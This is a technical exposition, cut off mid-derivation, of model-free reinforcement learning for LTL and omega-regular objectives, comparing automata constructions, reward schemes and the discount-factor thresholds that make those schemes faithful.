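# Convergence in the Limit Without Finite-Sample Bounds in Model-Free Omega-Regular Reinforcement Learning

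## Temporal objectives, automata and the kinds of guarantee a learner can have

In reinforcement learning, a learner finds good behaviour in an unknown environment by trial and error. It usually receives a numerical reward after each step and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Writing a reward that captures a task is hard, so some researchers have the user state the task as a formula of temporal logic, and a program derives the reward from the formula. These formulas describe infinite behaviour ("always", "again and again"), but the learner only ever sees finite stretches of it. The standard proofs that such a learner ends up with the best behaviour are therefore about the limit, and they do not give a number of steps after which training can stop.

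### Environments, policies and temporal objectives

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a starting state and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution P(s′ | s, a) over the next state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner knows S and A but not P. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the learner's access to the environment as a simulator with two functions. "Reset" returns to the starting state, and "step" takes an action and returns a next state drawn from P.

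A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history, and it is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. Following a policy forever produces a run, an infinite sequence of states and actions.

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested their method on a robot in a nursery in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. This section uses a simplified version of that task as an example. The robot moves on a grid of 20 cells. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. One cell holds a baby, one holds a charger, and one is a danger zone. The robot must check on the baby and return to the charger again and again, and must never enter the danger zone.

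Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such requirements with a few operators on top of "and", "or" and "not". X φ means that φ holds at the next step, F φ that φ holds eventually, G φ that φ holds always, and ψ U φ that ψ stays true until φ becomes true, which must happen at some point. Combinations matter more than the single operators. GF φ, "always eventually", means that φ holds infinitely often. FG φ, "eventually always", means that from some moment on φ never fails again. The robot's task is

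GF baby ∧ GF charger ∧ G ¬danger.

LTL can also express familiar control problems. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) writes balancing a pole on a cart as G up, driving an underpowered car up a hill as F goal, and swinging up a pendulum and holding it upright as FG up.

Omega-regular objectives are the requirements on infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, and LTL formulas describe some of them. A run either meets such an objective or does not. The quality of a policy is its satisfaction probability, which is the probability that a run under it meets the objective. An optimal policy has the highest satisfaction probability of any policy.

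How often the good event happens does not affect this. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two policies. The first is certain to make progress every ten steps, while the second has a 0.5 chance of making progress at every step and a 0.5 chance of never making any. The first is better, but a learner that only counts progress might well prefer the second, so translating the objective into rewards takes some care.

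### Automata that read a run

In the corridor between the baby and the charger, the robot should head for the baby if it has just charged and for the charger if it has just seen the baby. Its current cell doesn't determine which, so it needs a little memory. An automaton can hold that memory, and three states are enough for the nursery task: "baby next", "charger next" and a trap. Reaching the baby moves the automaton from "baby next" to "charger next", reaching the charger moves it back, and entering the danger zone moves it from either state into the trap permanently. The move back to "baby next" is the accepting transition. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it takes accepting transitions infinitely often, which happens here exactly when the robot fulfils the nursery task.

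This automaton is deterministic, so each observation leads to one next state. Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular objective, though. One exception is FG dock, "eventually stay in the dock forever". If a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs that meet this objective, it would eventually have to take an accepting transition while the robot stayed docked. If the robot then left for one step and returned, staying docked would still meet the objective, so another accepting transition would have to follow. Repeating this excursion after each accepting transition would produce a run that the automaton accepts even though the robot leaves the dock infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

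Allowing the automaton to choose between several next states removes the restriction, since nondeterministic Büchi automata cover all omega-regular objectives. But such an automaton accepts a run if any series of choices satisfies its acceptance condition, and the right choice may depend on what happens later. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give an automaton that has to guess at every step whether the next symbol will be a or b. It accepts every sequence, because some series of guesses is correct for each one. If a fair coin produces the symbols, a controller that has to guess as it goes gets the run accepted with probability 0, even though the true satisfaction probability is 1.

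A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) allows only limited guessing. Its states fall into an initial part and an accepting part. The accepting part contains all the accepting transitions, is deterministic, and has no transitions leading back out. In the version that Bozkurt and colleagues use, the initial part is deterministic too, and the only free choice is when to jump to the accepting part and where to land. For FG dock, the automaton stays in the initial part until it jumps, and the jump is a guess that the robot will stay docked from then on. If the robot then leaves the dock, the automaton falls into a trap. Jumping too early can thus spoil a run that would have met the objective. In principle, this doesn't reduce what the best policy can achieve, because another policy behaves identically in the environment and jumps later.

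Hahn and colleagues call an automaton "good for MDPs" if, in every finite MDP, the maximum probability of acceptance with its nondeterministic choices made on the fly equals the maximum probability of satisfying the objective. The usual LDBA constructions have this property.

### The product MDP

The learner runs the automaton alongside the environment. The states of the resulting product MDP are pairs (s, q), where s is the environment's state and q is the automaton's. An ordinary action moves s according to P, and the automaton updates q by reading the labels (baby, charger, danger) of the cells. The automaton's jumps become extra actions that change q and leave s unchanged. The learner therefore chooses jumps the same way it chooses the robot's movements.

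A learner does not need to construct the product in advance. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) note in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that a learner can sample from the product by updating the environment state and the automaton state separately. A memoryless policy on the product is a finite-memory policy in the environment, and with a suitable LDBA, some memoryless policy on the product is optimal for the original objective.

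Taking the product enlarges the state space. The simplified nursery task has 20 × 3 = 60 product states. The full version in Bozkurt and colleagues, which adds rules for notifying an adult if the baby wakes up, needs an LDBA with 47 states, so its product has 940.

The guesses also make learning harder. A learner works forwards and has to find the right jump by trial, wasting the rest of the episode when it picks a wrong one, whereas software that knows the model can find the right jump by working backwards from the accepting part. The number of possible jumps can be exponential in the size of the automaton the LDBA was built from. To address this, Hahn and colleagues proposed "slim" automata, which never allow more than two successors.

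### Where runs end up

A memoryless policy turns a finite product MDP into a Markov chain. A bottom strongly connected component (bottom component) of this chain is a set of states that a run cannot leave and in which every state can reach every other. With probability 1, a run enters a bottom component after finitely many steps and then visits every state in it infinitely often.

A run meets the objective if the bottom component it reaches contains an accepting transition, because the run then takes that transition infinitely often and the automaton accepts. If the component contains none, the run fails, however many accepting transitions it took on the way. A policy's satisfaction probability is therefore the probability of reaching an accepting bottom component.

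Suppose the robot's shortest route between baby and charger passes the danger zone, a trap it has a 0.1 chance of slipping into on each lap. A policy that takes this route forever collects accepting transitions until the robot slips, and it completes 20 laps with probability 0.9²⁰, about 12%. Its satisfaction probability is still zero, because the robot eventually slips with probability 1 and the trap is the only bottom component. A policy that takes the risk once, to reach a part of the nursery with a safe loop, has a satisfaction probability of 0.9.

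End components are the corresponding notion when no policy is fixed. An end component is a set of states, together with some of their available actions, where those actions never lead out of the set and connect every state in it to every other. Once inside, the controller can stay forever and keep visiting every state and transition in the component. The highest satisfaction probability is the highest probability of reaching an end component that contains an accepting transition.

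The possible transitions alone determine which sets are end components, but the chance of reaching those sets depends on the transition probabilities. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) rely on this separation in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* when they treat reaching a target set as the core problem behind all omega-regular objectives.

All of this needs a finite state space. With continuous states, a run may take infinitely many steps to reach a bottom component, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists guarantees for LTL objectives in continuous spaces as an open problem.

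### Q-learning and what "model-free" excludes

Q-learning is the standard algorithm here. It keeps one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the total future reward after taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the learner updates

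Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′ and α is a step size. The old estimate moves a little towards what the latest sample suggests. If the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the true values. The discount does the work in the proof: averaged over the possible next states, one round of updates shrinks the largest error by at least a factor γ.

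The algorithm is model-free because it never estimates P. Strehl, Li and colleagues (2006), in *PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, define a model-free algorithm as one that uses asymptotically less space than the |S|²|A| numbers needed to store an MDP. Q-learning needs |S||A|. With 940 product states and four movements, not counting the jumps, Q-learning stores 3,760 numbers, while storing the MDP would take about 3.5 million.

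This saving makes the result harder to check later. Without a record of which transitions exist, the learner cannot compute end components, so it cannot tell whether the loop its policy has settled into is a bottom component or whether the policy could still leave it and violate the objective.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Learning produces a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …. The best satisfaction probability is v*, and the satisfaction probability of πₙ is vₙ. A policy is ε-optimal if its satisfaction probability is within ε of v*.

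| Guarantee | Statement | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | vₙ → v* with probability 1 | Any behaviour for any finite time |
| PAC (probably approximately correct) | After N samples, with N computable in advance from the size of the problem, ε and δ, the policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ | A permanent shortfall of up to ε |
| Regret | The sum of the shortfalls v* − vₖ over K episodes grows more slowly than K | Bad episodes forever, if they become rare |

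The asymptotic guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it also holds for a learner that outputs arbitrary policies for its first billion episodes and only then starts Q-learning.

PAC comes in two versions. Yang and colleagues require one good policy after N samples, as in the table. Alur and colleagues bound the number of times the learner's current policy is not ε-optimal. In both, the user picks the accuracy ε and the failure probability δ, and knows the bound before training starts.

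Regret measures how much performance a learner loses, compared with an optimal policy, while it learns. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gives an algorithm whose total regret over K episodes grows like √K, so the average per episode falls like 1/√K. The user must supply a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities, and can then stop once the bound on the average is small enough. However, a learner's average regret can approach zero even if it fails infinitely often. For example, a learner that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and acts optimally in the others, has a regret of at most √K.

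Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, worked out how these notions relate for ordinary rewards over a fixed number of steps. Neither PAC nor a regret bound implies convergence to an optimal policy, and many PAC algorithms stop learning once they are within ε of optimal. The paper's stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, bounds the number of mistakes for all ε at once and implies convergence with high probability.

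For someone about to train a policy, the difference between the first two rows of the table comes down to the order of the quantifiers:

- **Asymptotic:** for each environment, ε and δ there is an N such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all policies from the N-th on are ε-optimal.
- **PAC:** for each size of environment, ε and δ there is an N that works for all environments of that size.

In the asymptotic statement, N may depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. Suppose a loose floorboard throws the robot into the danger zone with probability p each time it crosses. Seeing this happen at least once, with 95% confidence, takes about 3/p crossings, which is about 30 if p is 0.1 and three million if p is one in a million. N is finite for each value of p, but it cannot be determined from the nursery's size, which is always 20 cells and four movements. Yang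 and colleagues proved that a PAC guarantee in terms of size alone is impossible for LTL objectives that no fixed number of steps can decide.

### Two limits

The theory of model-free learning for omega-regular objectives takes two limits, in separate proofs. The convergence proof for Q-learning fixes γ below 1 and lets the number of samples go to infinity. The proof that the rewards represent the objective assumes the values are known exactly and lets γ, or another parameter with a similar role, go to 1. Bozkurt and colleagues show that each environment has a threshold below 1 such that, for every γ above it, the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest satisfaction probability.

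Setting γ to 1 does not help, because the error no longer shrinks from one round to the next and the update can have several fixed points. For example, if the robot can stand in a corner forever and the value of that corner wrongly starts at 1, every update leaves it at 1.

Like the asymptotic N, the threshold exists for every environment, but its value varies from one to the next. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, point out that it depends on the transition probabilities, which a model-free learner avoids estimating, so nobody can certify a fixed choice in advance. In their nursery experiment, Bozkurt and colleagues used γ = 0.99999 and 100,000 episodes, neither of which comes from the theorem.

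## Turning the automaton's acceptance condition into a reward

Q-learning needs a number after every step, but the automaton only gives its current state and whether its last transition was accepting. Training a policy for an omega-regular objective therefore first requires choosing a reward scheme, which turns this information into rewards and discounts. In *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues call a scheme faithful if a policy that maximises the reward also maximises the satisfaction probability, and effective if a learner finds such a policy quickly.

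Faithfulness is harder to achieve than it appears. Each of the two oldest schemes came with a theorem that a four-state counterexample later refuted.

### Rewards from Rabin pairs

*A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) used deterministic Rabin automata instead of LDBAs. These automata cover all omega-regular objectives without guessing. A Rabin automaton has a list of pairs of state sets (G₁, B₁), …, (Gₖ, Bₖ). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits G infinitely often and B only finitely often. FG dock, which no deterministic Büchi automaton can express, needs only one pair, in which G contains the docked states and B the undocked ones.

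The reward for pair i is a fixed w_G > 0 in states of Gᵢ, a fixed w_B < 0 in states of Bᵢ and zero elsewhere, with an ordinary discount factor γ. The learner solves one problem for each of the k pairs. The user then checks which of the k policies meets the objective by computing the strongly connected components of the Markov chains they produce.

Sadigh and colleagues stated a theorem that if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1, then there is a pair for which maximising the reward yields such a policy, provided γ is close enough to 1 and the penalty w_B is harsh enough. The idea is that a high γ makes it worthwhile to return to G forever, while a harsh penalty makes the policy stop visiting B. The theorem does not cover objectives that even the best policy sometimes fails to satisfy. The learner keeps a table of how often each action led to each state, so it isn't model-free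 in the sense of Strehl and colleagues. Later papers nevertheless treat this work as the start of the model-free line of research.

Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem in their 2018 paper on omega-regular objectives, using a grid of two rows and two columns. The robot starts in one corner. The action "rest" keeps it where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The start's row neighbour has the label g₀, its column neighbour has the label g₁, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label b, for bad. The objective is

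(FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b.

This is easy to satisfy with certainty. The robot goes once and then rests wherever it lands.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁, and the learner has to work on one of them at a time. Under the reward for g₀, the robot wants to end up in the g₀ cell. Call the best probability of getting there x. Going from the start succeeds with probability p. Otherwise the robot lands in the g₁ cell, and if it goes again, it returns to the start with probability 1 − p and enters the bad cell with probability p. Therefore

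x = p + (1 − p)² x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

The same calculation for the g₁ pair gives 1/(1 + p). With p = 0.5, both results are 2/3. A robot that has landed in the "wrong" good cell could stay there and meet the objective, but its reward makes it leave and risk the bad cell. Changing γ or the penalty doesn't help, because the right pair depends on where the robot lands, and the user has to choose the pair before training.

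### Why no other reward on the Rabin automaton works

*An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cleverer reward, such as one that combines the pairs, cannot fix this for Rabin automata in general unless the learner is given extra memory.

Their result concerns what they call memoryless translations, in which the reward for a step depends only on the automaton's transition and a fixed set of parameters, such as a discount factor or a penalty, which may be tuned to the environment. The result also assumes that the learner's goal is convex, meaning that if two memoryless policies are both optimal, so is any policy that flips a coin at each step to decide which of the two to follow. Discounted, total and average reward are all convex.

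A small example shows most of the proof. The objective is FG a ∨ FG b ("eventually only a, or eventually only b"), and a two-state Rabin automaton records the last symbol. The controller can choose a or b at every step.

- The policy "always a" satisfies the objective with probability 1.
- So does "always b". A faithful reward must therefore rank both as optimal, up to an arbitrarily small tolerance.
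- By convexity, a policy that flips a coin between a and b at every step is optimal for the reward too.
- That policy produces both symbols infinitely often with probability 1, so its satisfaction probability is 0.

No choice of reward values avoids the contradiction. The general theorem concerns sets of automaton states that a run can visit infinitely often. For a deterministic automaton, a memoryless translation to a convex goal can exist only if every union of accepted sets is accepted and every union of rejected sets is rejected, provided a run can visit that union infinitely often. Rabin automata can violate the condition on accepted sets, as the example shows.

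Büchi automata satisfy both rules. A set of transitions is accepted if it contains at least one accepting transition. Joining an accepted set with other sets doesn't remove that transition, and joining sets that have no accepting transitions doesn't create one. The theorem covers only deterministic automata, so it doesn't by itself show that LDBAs work, but the constructions by Hahn and colleagues and by Bozkurt and colleagues do.

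In the four-cell grid, an LDBA helps because it makes the choice of pair an action. Its accepting part has one piece for "g₀ from now on" and another for "g₁ from now on". The robot moves, sees where it has landed, and only then jumps to the matching piece, so the same learner can respond to either outcome. The policy that Hahn and colleagues trained on this grid with an LDBA satisfied the objective with probability 1.

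Rabin automata can still be used with a larger state space. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) adds the index of a Rabin pair to the learner's state, so the number of states grows linearly with the number of pairs. A Rabin automaton can also be converted to a parity automaton, which numbers its states and accepts a run if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is odd. Parity automata have a faithful memoryless translation, but Hahn and colleagues note that the conversion can increase the number of states factorially.

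### The same reward for every accepting transition

With a Büchi automaton, the obvious scheme is to give a fixed reward for each accepting transition and discount as usual. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening proposed an early version of this for LDBAs in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

The automaton can have several accepting sets F₁, …, F_f, and a run has to visit all of them infinitely often. The nursery task would have one set for the baby and one for the charger. Rewarding every visit to any set would let the robot collect rewards by sitting next to the charger. The method therefore keeps an "accepting frontier", which records the accepting states that the run still has to visit in the current round. Reaching a state on the frontier gives a fixed reward r_p > 0, and every other step gives zero. The method then removes the visited set from the frontier, and resets the frontier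 when the round is complete. The discount factor γ is constant.

Hasanbeig and colleagues stated that the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. They argued informally that satisfying the property is the only source of reward. But the reward comes from individual visits, so a policy can collect more by visiting more often, even if this makes the visits less likely to continue forever.

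Hahn and colleagues built their risk-reward example around this gap. The objective is G ¬blue ∧ GF green. At the start, the robot can choose a safe or a risky action. The safe action leads with certainty to a loop that takes an accepting transition every other step. The risky action leads with probability p to a green cell, where the robot can take an accepting transition at every step, and with probability 1 − p to the blue cell, which permanently violates the objective. The safe action therefore satisfies the objective with probability 1, and the risky action with probability p.

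Suppose p is 0.9, each accepting transition pays 1, and both routes start paying one step after the choice. The discounted totals are

safe: γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

risky: 0.9 (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.9 γ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 these totals are about 50 for the safe route and 89 for the risky one, so a learner that maximizes discounted reward takes the risky route. The risky total is 0.9(1 + γ) times the safe one, so the risky route wins for every γ above 1/9. Moving γ closer to 1 increases its advantage, because the comparison approaches one of reward per step, which is 0.9 for the risky route and 0.5 for the safe one. This scheme therefore has no threshold for γ above which the learner correctly prefers the safe route.

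The example also refutes the theorem of Sadigh and colleagues for automata with a single Rabin pair, since a Büchi condition is a Rabin pair with an empty B. A penalty for each step after entering the blue cell would fix this particular case, but the acceptance condition contains no such penalty. The required size of the penalty also depends on the risk. With γ close to 1, it would have to exceed 4 per step at p = 0.9 and 499 per step at p = 0.999. Someone who doesn't know the transition probabilities therefore can't tell how large the penalty must be.

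In practice, the scheme often gives good policies anyway. Hahn and colleagues say that a later method by Hasanbeig and others, which uses a constant discount factor, is not technically correct but usually works. They also ran Q-learning with a fixed reward on the risk-reward example, with p = 0.9 and γ = 0.99999, and it returned the safe policy. Since the risky policy yields more reward, they concluded that Q-learning had not converged to a policy that maximises the reward. Longer training could therefore have made the result worse. A good test result under this scheme is evidence about the policy tested, but it is little evidence about the method.

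### Ending the run in a rewarded sink

Hahn and colleagues removed the incentive for frequent visits by letting each run collect at most one reward. Their construction changes the product MDP in three steps:

1. Add a new state t, the sink, which a run never leaves.
2. Choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Whenever a run takes an accepting transition, send it to t with probability 1 − ζ.
3. Multiply the probabilities of the transition's original destinations by ζ, so that the run otherwise carries on as before.

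The learner maximises the probability of reaching t. As with the product MDP, it doesn't need to build the modified version. At each accepting transition, with probability 1 − ζ, a small program gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

A run that takes accepting transitions forever reaches the sink t with probability 1, because the probability of avoiding t through n accepting transitions is ζⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows. How often accepting transitions occur affects only how long the run takes to reach t. In the risk-reward example, the safe action reaches t with probability 1 and the risky one with probability 0.9, so the safe action correctly ranks higher for every ζ.

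Errors come from transient accepting transitions. Recall the nursery robot whose short route carries a 0.1 risk of slipping into the danger zone on each lap. Its satisfaction probability is 0, but it may reach the sink before it slips. With ζ = 0.99, the probability x of doing so satisfies

x = 0.9 (0.01 + 0.99 x), which gives x ≈ 0.083.

With ζ = 0.9999 it falls to about 0.0009. The surrogate objective is thus never lower than the satisfaction probability, and the excess shrinks as ζ approaches 1. Hahn and colleagues proved that each environment has a threshold for ζ above which any policy that maximizes the probability of reaching the sink also maximizes the probability of satisfying the objective. If some policy satisfies the objective with certainty, any ζ between 0 and 1 works, because a policy reaches the sink with probability 1 only if its satisfaction probability is 1. Sadigh and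 colleagues had tried to cover this case.

The construction relies on the Büchi condition, which has only good events. Ending a run early at an accepting transition is safe if the policy has settled into an accepting bottom component, because more accepting transitions would follow. Under a Rabin condition, a visit to G alone is little evidence of acceptance, because the policy might also keep visiting B, and those visits would have to cancel rewards that the run has already collected.

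One practical problem with the scheme is that the reward comes late. A nursery robot on a safe loop needs an average of 1/(1 − ζ) laps to reach the sink. With 20 steps per lap, that is 2,000 steps for a single reward at ζ = 0.99 and 200,000 at ζ = 0.9999.

Ties between actions can also cause a policy to fail. Suppose a state has two actions that both lead straight back to it, and only one is an accepting transition. Taking the other action once doesn't stop the robot from taking the accepting one later, so the probability of reaching the sink is 1 for both. A policy that breaks the tie the wrong way could repeat the useless action forever. Mungojerrie, the software in which Hahn and colleagues tested the scheme, avoids this by choosing at random among all actions with the highest value. Choosing at random is safe with a Büchi condition for the same reason that joining accepted sets is.

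Without discounting, Q-learning can also get stuck on wrong values, as with the robot in the corner. This can happen even if all estimates start at 0. In an example from Hahn and colleagues, ζ and the step size are both 0.5. One action takes an accepting transition but leads to a dead end with probability 1/4, and another stays in place. After a lucky series of n rewards, the estimate for the accepting action is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If the robot then stays in place many times, the estimate for staying rises towards the same number. The estimate for staying can never fall again, although the true value is at most 3/4.

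### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues designed their scheme to avoid this problem. It discounts every step, so Q-learning has a unique solution to converge to, and it pays at every visit to an accepting state instead of once per run. (They mark states as accepting, where Hahn and colleagues mark transitions.) The scheme has two discount factors, γ_B for accepting states and γ for all others:

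| | Reward | Discount on everything later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting state | 1 − γ_B | γ_B |
| Any other state | 0 | γ |

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of all the states before it. The Q-learning update is unchanged except that the reward and discount factor depend on the current state.

The rewards are scaled so that the return never exceeds 1. A run that stays in accepting states forever earns (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. For the value to approximate a satisfaction probability, a run with only finitely many accepting states must also earn almost nothing, and a run with infinitely many must earn almost 1, even if those states are far apart.

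A run that visits accepting states only b times earns at most 1 − γ_B^b. With γ_B = 0.99 and b = 20, this limit is 0.18, so γ_B has to be close to 1 if runs can pass through many transient accepting states.

Now take a loop of n steps with one accepting state. Its value, starting from that state, is

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹) ≈ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)).

The ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) therefore determines how much value the learner loses while waiting for an accepting state. With 20 steps per lap and the nursery experiment's values of γ = 0.99999 and γ_B = 0.99, the ratio is 0.001 and the loop has a value of 0.98. If both factors are 0.99999, the ratio is 1 and the value drops to 0.05, or one twentieth. The value then measures the number of accepting states per step, as with a fixed reward.

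For this reason, Bozkurt and colleagues require γ_B to be a function of γ for which

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0 as γ → 1.

Both factors approach 1, but γ must do so much faster than γ_B, for example with 1 − γ_B equal to the square root of 1 − γ. Then, for a fixed policy, the value of every state converges to the policy's satisfaction probability. The threshold result follows because there are only finitely many memoryless policies.

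In the risk-reward example with the same two factors, the safe loop is worth about 0.999 and the risky action about 0.9, so the learner now prefers the safe loop. Readers who see that a policy was trained with "a discount factor of 0.99999" should therefore also ask for γ_B, since the same γ can be used in a faithful scheme or in one that rewards frequency.

### Paying earlier with a single parameter

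In *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) returned to the sink construction and found two ways to give reward before the end of the run.

The total-reward scheme keeps the sink but pays 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there, and doesn't discount. This may look like the fixed reward again, but the sink limits how much a run can collect. Each accepting transition ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can end only once, so

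probability of reaching the sink = (1 − ζ) × expected number of accepting transitions.

The expected reward is the old surrogate objective divided by a constant, so it ranks policies the same way. In the nursery with ζ = 0.99, the expected reward is 90 for a policy that takes a 0.1 risk once before entering a safe loop, and about 8.3 for the policy that takes the risk on every lap. Multiplying by 0.01 gives the probabilities of reaching the sink, 0.9 and 0.083.

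The other scheme removes the sink. With the sink in place, a run is still going after i accepting transitions only if it has avoided the sink i times, which has probability ζⁱ. A reward of 1 with probability ζⁱ has the same expected value as a certain reward of ζⁱ. The learner can therefore work on the unmodified product MDP and receive 1 for the first accepting transition, ζ for the next, then ζ², and so on. A run with n accepting transitions earns

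1 + ζ + … + ζⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ).

This is called the ζ-biased discount, and it applies only when the run takes an accepting transition. An implementation can give a reward of 1 at each accepting transition and multiply the value of everything that follows by ζ, so it doesn't need to count the transitions.

Q-learning still needs an ordinary discount factor γ < 1 at each step to converge. Adding it gives a discount of γ at ordinary transitions and ζγ at accepting ones. Hahn and colleagues point out that this is the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with γ_B = ζγ, apart from a constant factor in the rewards. The nursery experiment, for example, corresponds to ζ ≈ 0.99001. Hahn and colleagues argue that their version is easier to understand because ζ makes the reward faithful and γ separately makes the learner converge. In practice the parameters aren't independent, since γ has to be close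 enough to 1 for the chosen ζ that waiting reduces the return only slightly.

Hahn and colleagues compared the sink, the total reward, the ζ-biased discount and the fixed reward on eleven benchmark problems, using Q-learning with γ = 0.99999. They tried many settings for each scheme. The table gives the shortest training times, in seconds, among settings where the learner's value estimate was near the highest possible reward and the policy's satisfaction probability was within 1% of the best.

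| Problem | Sink | Total reward | ζ-biased discount | Fixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with random wind | 52.3 | 56.6 | 4.3 | 67.6 |
| Large frozen lake | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.1 | 25.3 |

The sink and the ζ-biased discount performed similarly overall on the eleven problems. The total reward did worse than expected given how often it rewards the agent, and Q-learning overestimated its values by a factor of up to about 3.5. The total reward varies a lot between runs because a lucky run can avoid the sink for a long time. Q-learning tends to overestimate when returns are noisy because it takes the maximum over its estimates, and without discounting those estimates can grow without bound. Hahn and colleagues don't know whether other learning algorithms would have the same problem.

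### Choosing a scheme

For a user with an existing learning library, the software may decide the matter. The sink works with any standard algorithm, because it only needs a reward and the end of an episode. The ζ-biased discount and the two-discount scheme need an algorithm that accepts a different discount factor in each state, and in return they pay much earlier. The fixed reward is the easiest to implement, but a policy trained with it has no theorem behind it, even in the limit. (Faithful translations of Büchi conditions to average reward also exist, but they need a different kind of learner.)

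| Scheme | Parameters | What is proved |
|---|---|---|
| Rabin pairs (Sadigh and colleagues) | Pair i, penalty w_B, discount γ | Not faithful, even when some policy succeeds with certainty. For Rabin automata in general, no memoryless reward with a convex goal is |
| Fixed reward on an LDBA (Hasanbeig and colleagues) | Constant discount γ | Not faithful: in the risk-reward example, the wrong policy is optimal for all γ close to 1 |
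| Sink (Hahn and colleagues) | ζ | Faithful above a threshold that depends on the environment, and for every ζ if some policy succeeds with certainty |
| Two discounts (Bozkurt and colleagues) | γ, and γ_B as a function of γ | Values converge to satisfaction probabilities as γ → 1. Faithful above a threshold that depends on the environment |
| Total reward with sink (Hahn and colleagues) | ζ | Ranks all memoryless policies as the sink does at the same ζ |
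| ζ-biased discount (Hahn and colleagues) | ζ, plus the learner's own γ | Without γ, ranks all memoryless policies as the sink does. With γ, equivalent to two discounts with γ_B = ζγ |

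## How close to one the discount factor must be

The faithful reward schemes work only when ζ or γ is above a threshold that varies by environment. The short proofs that this threshold exists give formulas for values that are high enough, but a user needs the transition probabilities to evaluate these formulas.

### The threshold for the sink scheme

In the sink scheme, each accepting transition ends the run in a rewarded sink with probability 1 − ζ. Take any memoryless policy and write v for its satisfaction probability and u for its probability of reaching the sink. Write f for the expected number of transient accepting transitions, meaning those that a run takes before it enters a bottom component. Hahn and colleagues proved in their 2018 paper that

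v ≤ u ≤ v + (1 − ζ) f.

The left-hand inequality holds because a run that would meet the objective reaches the sink with probability 1. The right-hand inequality holds because a run that would end up in a rejecting bottom component can reach the sink only through a transient accepting transition. Each such transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, so a run that would take k of them reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Averaged over all runs, this adds at most (1 − ζ) f to the satisfaction probability. The number f is finite because a run in a finite Markov chain enters a bottom component after finitely many steps on average.

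For each policy, u therefore approaches v as ζ approaches 1. A single threshold for all policies exists because there are only finitely many memoryless ones. Let v* be the best satisfaction probability, δ the gap between v* and the best policy that falls short of it, and f_max the largest f of any memoryless policy. If (1 − ζ) f_max < δ, every policy that isn't optimal has

u ≤ v + (1 − ζ) f_max < v + δ ≤ v*,

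while an optimal policy has u ≥ v*. The policy with the highest u must then be optimal, so any ζ above 1 − δ/f_max is high enough.

To evaluate this formula, a user would already need to know most of what training would reveal: the satisfaction probabilities of the best and second-best policies, and the largest average number of accepting transitions that any policy takes before its runs settle.

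### A policy that always fails and still wins

A small example shows what happens below the threshold. A robot in the starting state can choose action a or action b. Action b leads to an accepting loop with probability 0.8 and to a trap with probability 0.2. Action a leads to a ledge, where every step is an accepting transition but also drops the robot into the trap with probability p. The robot eventually falls into the trap with probability 1 after choosing a, so the satisfaction probability is 0.8 for b and 0 for a.

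The surrogate value of b is 0.8 for every ζ. On the ledge, each step takes the robot to the rewarded sink with probability 1 − ζ. If that doesn't happen, the robot is still on the ledge with probability 1 − p. The surrogate value x of action a therefore satisfies

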